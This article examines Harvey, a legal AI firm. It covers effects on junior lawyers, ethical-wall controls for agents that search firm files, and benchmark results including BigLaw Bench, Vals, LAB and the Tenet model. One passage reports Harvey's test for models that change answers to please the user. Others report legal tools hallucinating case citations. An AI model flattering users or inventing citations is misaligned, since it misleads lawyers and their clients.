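Who pays when an error gets past the reviewer depends on the contract, and software suppliers commonly cap their liability. In his March post, Pereyra treated the risk as the firm's, warning that malpractice exposure would make the productivity gain "worthless" for a firm that ran agents without ethical walls it could audit. A supplier that takes part of the fee through revenue sharing could find it harder to justify bearing none of the loss.

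### Whether AI replaces or trains junior lawyers

Both founders expect AI to take over much junior work and say that young lawyers will benefit. Harvey (2023) wrote in an unsigned April text that the technology would free knowledge workers for strategy, advice and judgment. Weinberg said much the same in 2025, arguing that nobody goes to law school to sit in a data room for ten years. In an early 2026 interview with the news site Observer, he said that AI would create more opportunities for mentorship if firms used it well. He also said that the industry must keep investing in junior talent, and that Harvey was building an internship programme and working with law schools.

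Pereyra has been more willing to admit a problem. He told 3 Geeks and a Law Blog that the models' progress "is scary" and would probably bring structural changes. He suggested to Pioneers of AI that staffing at firms might fall closer to one associate per partner. But in January 2026 he predicted much larger law firms, so the total number of junior lawyers could rise or fall.

His proposed remedy resembles a flight simulator. A trainee would work through an entire simulated merger or lawsuit and get feedback from a simulated client and simulated partners. Developers could use the same environment to train AI agents. He presented this as a next step, not as an existing Harvey product.

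Lawyers have so far learned to check work largely by doing it. Weinberg acknowledged this when he explained that Harvey needs mid-level lawyers to evaluate output because juniors who could do it would no longer be junior. Pereyra argues that the tasks clients refuse to pay for teach very little, and that a lawyer learns most from the first few contracts. He also says Harvey's engineers learn faster now that they delegate routine coding to models. That is one employer's impression, and it may not carry over to law, because a bad clause can go unnoticed for years, whereas engineers often find out quickly that their code has failed.

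### Confidentiality when agents search a firm's files

In November 2022 Pereyra told TechCrunch that Harvey anonymised user data, deleted it after a set time and did not "cross-contaminate" data between clients. In 2025 he said Harvey had dedicated computing capacity, separate from the model suppliers' consumer services, and could isolate each customer's data. These measures protect a law firm's files from outsiders but do not control which files its own lawyers may see.

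Law firms use ethical walls to keep information from passing between teams that act for clients with conflicting interests. A firm may need one, for example, when a new partner knows the secrets of a client's opponent from working at a competitor. If the wall fails, a court can disqualify the whole firm from the case. Opinion 512 warned in 2024 that an AI tool that learns from its inputs could reveal one client's information to lawyers in the same firm who are working for another.

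In his March 2026 post, Pereyra called these barriers "the most important unsolved problem in legal AI". In his example, a lawyer asks an agent to review part of a share purchase agreement. The agent might retrieve 50 documents, including a misfiled one or one about a company with a similar name. If any of them is behind a wall, retrieving it is already a breach, even if the lawyer never sees the result. An agent might also remember a fact from one client's matter and use it in another's. An associate may review 30 to 50 documents a day, but an agent can process hundreds in minutes, too many for a supervisor to follow.

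Pereyra concluded that software has to enforce the walls automatically. An agent should work only within a single client matter and take its permissions from the firm's existing conflict and document systems. Harvey should log every document it opens, so that the firm can prove to a court that the wall held. When the agent cannot confirm that it may read a document, it should skip it and flag the gap. He accepts that this can make the work less complete. The skipped document might contain a risk the lawyer needed to know about, so someone with the right access has to follow up the flag.

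Harvey released part of this on 23 July 2026. According to unsigned company text (Harvey, 2026), firms can now copy their ethical wall settings from Intapp, whose software manages these walls for more than 70% of the Am Law 100. Harvey then applies the settings across its products, blocks access it cannot confirm and records each attempt. In a statement published by Intapp, Weinberg said the partnership ensures that the walls lawyers already rely on "are enforced inside Harvey".

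Firms need an Intapp cloud licence and a separate connector licence to use it. The July announcement does not explain how Harvey keeps an agent's memory of one matter separate from other matters. Copied settings also depend on accurate filing, so a confidential document in the wrong folder could still reach the wrong team.

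## What tests show about reliability

Very few published tests measure the product that Harvey's customers use. Harvey ran one in 2024, and the testing company Vals AI ran another in early 2025. Most later tests cover the models underlying such products, run with simple tools and without Harvey's software or licensed databases. The founders' earlier trial with 100 landlord-tenant questions tested only GPT-3.

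### Harvey's own test of 2024

In August 2024 Harvey published results from BigLaw Bench, a set of tasks that its lawyers modelled on time entries, which are lawyers' records of the work they bill for. Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024) lists examples such as finding contradictions among five trial exhibits and drafting a board resolution. Harvey's assistant scored 74% and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 61%, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Launches Legal GenAI Evaluation System* (2024).

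Harvey calculated the 74% by giving points for each thing an answer needed, subtracting points for faults such as hallucinations or irrelevant material, and dividing the result by the points available, so it is not an accuracy rate. An answer that earned nine points out of ten and lost two for an invented fact would score 70%, and so would a sound answer that left out three points' worth of material. The score therefore doesn't show whether a lawyer would have to correct an answer or add to it.

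Harvey also calculated a source score, the share of correct statements that come with an accurate source. Harvey's system scored 68%, GPT-4o 24% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 8%. The comparison favoured Harvey, because its researchers did not ask the general models for sources, having found that such requests made the answers worse and led models to invent quotations and page numbers. Harvey's *BigLaw Bench* (2024) explains that a reference to the right document was enough, although Harvey aims for its product to link to the exact passage. Even by that standard, about a third of the correct statements from Harvey's system lacked an accurate source.

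Harvey added a post on hallucinations to the series in October 2024, but any rate from that time describes models the company has since replaced. *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) gives no hallucination rate. Harvey said there that it still measures hallucination but finds the main score a better guide to what models can do.

By then general models had risen from about 60% to about 90% on the main score. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 reached 90.9% in May 2026. General models now do much better on Harvey's test than Harvey's own system did in 2024. Harvey's February 2026 post has no new score for the product, so it is unclear how much Harvey's software adds to a current model on these tasks.

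Harvey has also used the tasks to check whether a model tells lawyers what they want to hear. Its researchers asked a question about an investor's contractual rights neutrally, then as each of the two interested sides. The correct prediction was the same every time. Harvey said the test helped it identify models that changed their answers to please the user, but did not name them. Lawyers usually ask on behalf of one side, so this error could easily occur in practice.

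### An outside comparison with lawyers

Vals AI published the first outside comparison of Harvey with human lawyers in February 2025. Eight law firms, including Reed Smith and McDermott Will & Emery, helped create more than 500 samples of legal work, according to LawSites' *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025). Vals compared tools from four companies with a group of lawyers who received the tasks as ordinary client requests and did not know they were in a study. Software graded the work.

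Harvey entered six of the seven tasks. Vals AI's *Harvey Assistant* (2025) gives these scores and margins of error:

| Task | Harvey | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about documents | 94.8% ± 2.5 | 70.1% ± 5.2 |
| Building a chronology | 80.2% ± 3.6 | 80.2% ± 3.6 |
| Analysing transcripts | 77.8% ± 5.7 | 53.7% ± 6.8 |
| Extracting data | 75.1% ± 3.2 | 71.1% ± 3.2 |
| Summarising documents | 72.1% ± 3.2 | 50.3% ± 3.6 |
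| Redlining | 65.0% ± 5.0 | 79.7% ± 4.8 |

Harvey clearly beat the lawyers on document questions, transcripts and summaries. The margins of error overlap for data extraction, and the two tied on chronologies. The lawyers were clearly better at redlining (marking proposed changes in a contract), a central part of the deal work Harvey sells its software for.

The lawyers came from Cognia Law, an outside provider of legal services, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. They may not be typical of associates at the large law firms that use Harvey. They also had no reason to write for a grader. A lawyer who gives a client only the main points could lose marks for leaving out details the client never wanted, which may partly explain why the lawyers scored only 50% on summaries.

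The companies chose which tasks to enter. Harvey stayed out of the seventh, research in EDGAR, the US database of company filings, where the lawyers beat the only tool that took part by 15 points. After Vals had written the report, LexisNexis withdrew from every task except legal research. Because companies could opt out, the published results probably look better than they would have in a compulsory test. Still, Vals's comparison is the best outside evidence about Harvey's product, and strong evidence that it was good at answering questions about documents in early 2025. The comparison is almost two years old, and Harvey has changed its models since.

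### Legal research and false citations

Vals did not test Harvey on finding case law, the work most likely to put an invented case in a court filing. Its later study of legal research also left out Harvey; Xira reported that the study compared lawyers with Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT.

The best-known study of hallucination in legal research also did not include Harvey. A Stanford team tested tools whose makers said that grounding had removed the problem, and the preprint, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), cites such claims from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters and Casetext. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, the tools hallucinated on at least one question in six. The published version, Magesh (2025), reports that Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, a Thomson Reuters product, answered accurately 42% of the time.

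These rates do not apply to Harvey, which has different software and models, and the tested tools have changed since 2024. But the study confirmed that grounding does not prevent hallucination. Damien Charlotin writes in LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* that most companies in the field have since stopped claiming to be free of hallucinations.

Court records add little evidence about Harvey's reliability. No court order that names Harvey over false citations has come to light, but judges often do not identify the software. In one Mississippi case from June 2026, lawyers on both sides cited invented cases. Vaquill's *AI hallucination sanctions tracker* describes one as having used generative AI and the other "an AI tool", but does not name either product. In a patent case, a lawyer whom the judge fined $5,000 said he had used ChatGPT, according to The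 Law Reporters' *AI-generated ‘Hallucinations’ in Patent Case*. A Harvey user could have filed a false citation without any order naming the company. Even a complete list of such cases would not give an error rate, because nobody counts the filings that lawyers prepared with each product and then corrected.

### The Legal Agent Benchmark

Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, or LAB, tests AI agents on longer tasks. The version that Harvey released in May 2026 has 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas and more than 75,000 grading criteria. For each task, the agent receives an instruction of about 50 words and a folder of documents, some of them irrelevant, and has to produce a finished piece of work such as a memo.

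In an example from Grupen and colleagues, a fictional buyer wants to acquire a software company for $458 million. The agent must find the change-of-control clauses, which give the other party to a contract certain rights if the company is sold. The folder of documents includes eight important contracts and nine legal issues that Harvey planted. The agent's memo must meet 57 criteria. For example, it must point out that a certain licence stops being exclusive after a sale, and it must add up the buyer's total financial exposure. AI models grade each criterion as a pass or a fail. The agent passes the task only if it meets all 57, and its all-pass rate is the share of tasks it passes.

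*Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports low first scores on a private set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 7.1%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 2.1%. Opus 4.7 took about 22 minutes and $51 per task. It had scored 90.9% on BigLaw Bench, where tasks are shorter and partly correct answers get partial credit. Agents that checked a draft and then revised it had all-pass rates 1.5 points higher on average. That is a large difference at these scores, but the better models may simply check their work more often.

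In July, Harvey (2026) reported an 11.7% pass rate for Claude Opus 5 in early testing. All of these results are for general models in a standard test set-up, so they do not show how often Harvey's product would pass.

Vals and Artificial Analysis, another independent testing company, now run their own versions on 120 private tasks from Harvey. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), updated on 19 November, ranks Google's Gemini 4 Argon first with 27.08% and Meta's Muse Ember second with 25.00%. With 120 tasks, a score near 27% has a standard error of about four points, so the order of the leaders could easily change if the test were repeated. Before this version, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no agent could meet. Under all-pass grading, one impossible criterion fails the whole task, so as many as 17 of the 120 tasks may have been impossible to pass before the change.

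The *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, the newest version from Artificial Analysis, adds a check for material hallucinations. These are hallucinations that would mislead a reader on a point of substance, and a task containing one scores zero even if the work meets every criterion. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 leads with 20.8% and about one material hallucination in every 33 tasks. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met more of the criteria, 96.0% against 94.4%, but averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and scored 8.9%. Harvey's criteria alone would not have shown this difference, which matters to a lawyer who has to sign the work.

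Scores from different versions can't be compared, so the rise from 7.1% in May to 27.08% in November does not measure progress. Results for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 show how much the set-up matters. Moonshot reported a score of 26.7% on Artificial Analysis's first version, but the model scored 10.8% in the Vals results that Fireworks AI, Harvey's training partner, cited in its account of Tenet. Artificial Analysis used its own tools and a single AI grader for that version, according to its *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), while Vals used two graders and Harvey's tools.

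Both companies also rely on Harvey's tasks and criteria. Ambrogi pointed out in LawSites that a company with products to sell had decided what counts as good legal work. The low scores support Harvey's argument that law firms need more than a general model, so they don't hurt its business.

### Why so few tasks pass

The long lists of criteria explain much of the gap between high criterion pass rates and low all-pass rates. In Vals's November results, GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6% of criteria. If every task had 62 criteria (roughly 75,000 criteria divided by 1,200 tasks), and failing one didn't affect the model's chance of failing another, its chance of meeting all 62 would be 0.946^62, or about 3%.

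GPT-6.2 Astra actually passed 16.25% of the tasks. The result for Claude Opus 5 looks similar. It passed 11.7%, but if it met about 94% of the criteria and its errors were independent, it would have passed only about 2%. Perhaps errors cluster, so that a model fails many criteria on some tasks and none on others. This would help lawyers if they could tell in advance which tasks would have many errors.

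However, differences in task length could produce the same result. Harvey says that tasks average 50 criteria and that the largest have hundreds. If every task had 50 criteria, the estimate for GPT-6.2 Astra would rise from 3% to 6%. If half the tasks had 20 criteria and half had 104, the average would still be 62, but the model would pass about 17% of tasks even if its errors were fully independent, because short tasks are much easier to pass. The scores therefore suggest that errors cluster but do not prove it.

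### Whether all-pass grading is too strict

Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of criteria in Vals's test, so it missed about two in an average task. Under all-pass grading, a draft fails whether those two are a date and a formatting choice, which a lawyer can fix in minutes, or serious omissions.

Harvey gives partial credit elsewhere. Two months before LAB's release, Toulme (2026) wrote in *Introducing BigLaw Bench* that many partly correct answers to legal research questions still help a lawyer, but that answers meeting less than about 60% of the criteria are unhelpful. An answer that cites the main cases but gets the analysis slightly wrong can still save a lawyer time at the start. Harvey also gave partial credit when it trained Tenet, with a bonus for perfect work.

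All-pass grading is a reasonable standard for work that nobody will review, but it is too strict for a draft that a lawyer will check. The criterion pass rate is too lenient, because a draft that meets 96% of the criteria sounds nearly finished even if the missing 4% is hard to find. Artificial Analysis also reports how often a model misses no more than one or two criteria, which is a useful compromise.

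The most useful test would compare the time lawyers take to find and fix the errors in an AI draft with the time they take to do the whole job themselves. None of these benchmarks does this, so they don't show whether the tools save time overall, which Paul, Weiss also could not determine in its own trial.

### Tenet

Harvey introduced Tenet on 20 August 2026 as a research preview. It is based on Kimi K3, an open-weight model whose trained parameters Moonshot published for others to run and modify. Harvey and Fireworks AI had the model work through about 1,750 simulated legal assignments built like LAB tasks. Another AI model graded each attempt, and training made the model being trained more likely to repeat what it did in the better attempts. This took two months on about 150 Nvidia chips, and Harvey says it used no customer data.

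Tenet passed 19.7% of the private LAB tasks, compared with 10.8% for the original Kimi K3, according to Fireworks AI. Its cost per task was almost the same, at $5.92 against $5.62. The gain is probably real, but Harvey ran the Tenet test itself and took the Kimi K3 score from Vals. Tenet had also been trained on tasks with the same structure. On a related test of 50 contract tasks, it scored 11.3% against 9.3%, a difference of about one task.

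Tests from other companies are a better check on whether the training carries over to unfamiliar work. On the corporate law part of Mercor's APEX-Agents benchmark, the score rose from 58.8% to 74.0%, but more than half of that gain came from the tools Harvey ran Tenet with. Kimi K3 scored 67.5% with the same tools before any legal training. Redline Bench, Crosby's contract negotiation test, gives a clearer measure of the training because Harvey used Crosby's standard set-up. Tenet scored 55.5% there, up from 49.3%.

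The Next Web wrote that Harvey had put Chinese open weights "underneath privileged client work", but according to Harvey's announcement, the company still had to bring the research into its product. Tenet is not among the 44 models Vals ranked in November, so its LAB score still lacks an outside check.

The same research included a test closer in size to a real acquisition, with up to 80 million tokens of documents per task. No existing model or coding agent met more than 43.8% of the criteria. Harvey reached 60.1% by training a different open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to hand parts of the reading to other agents.
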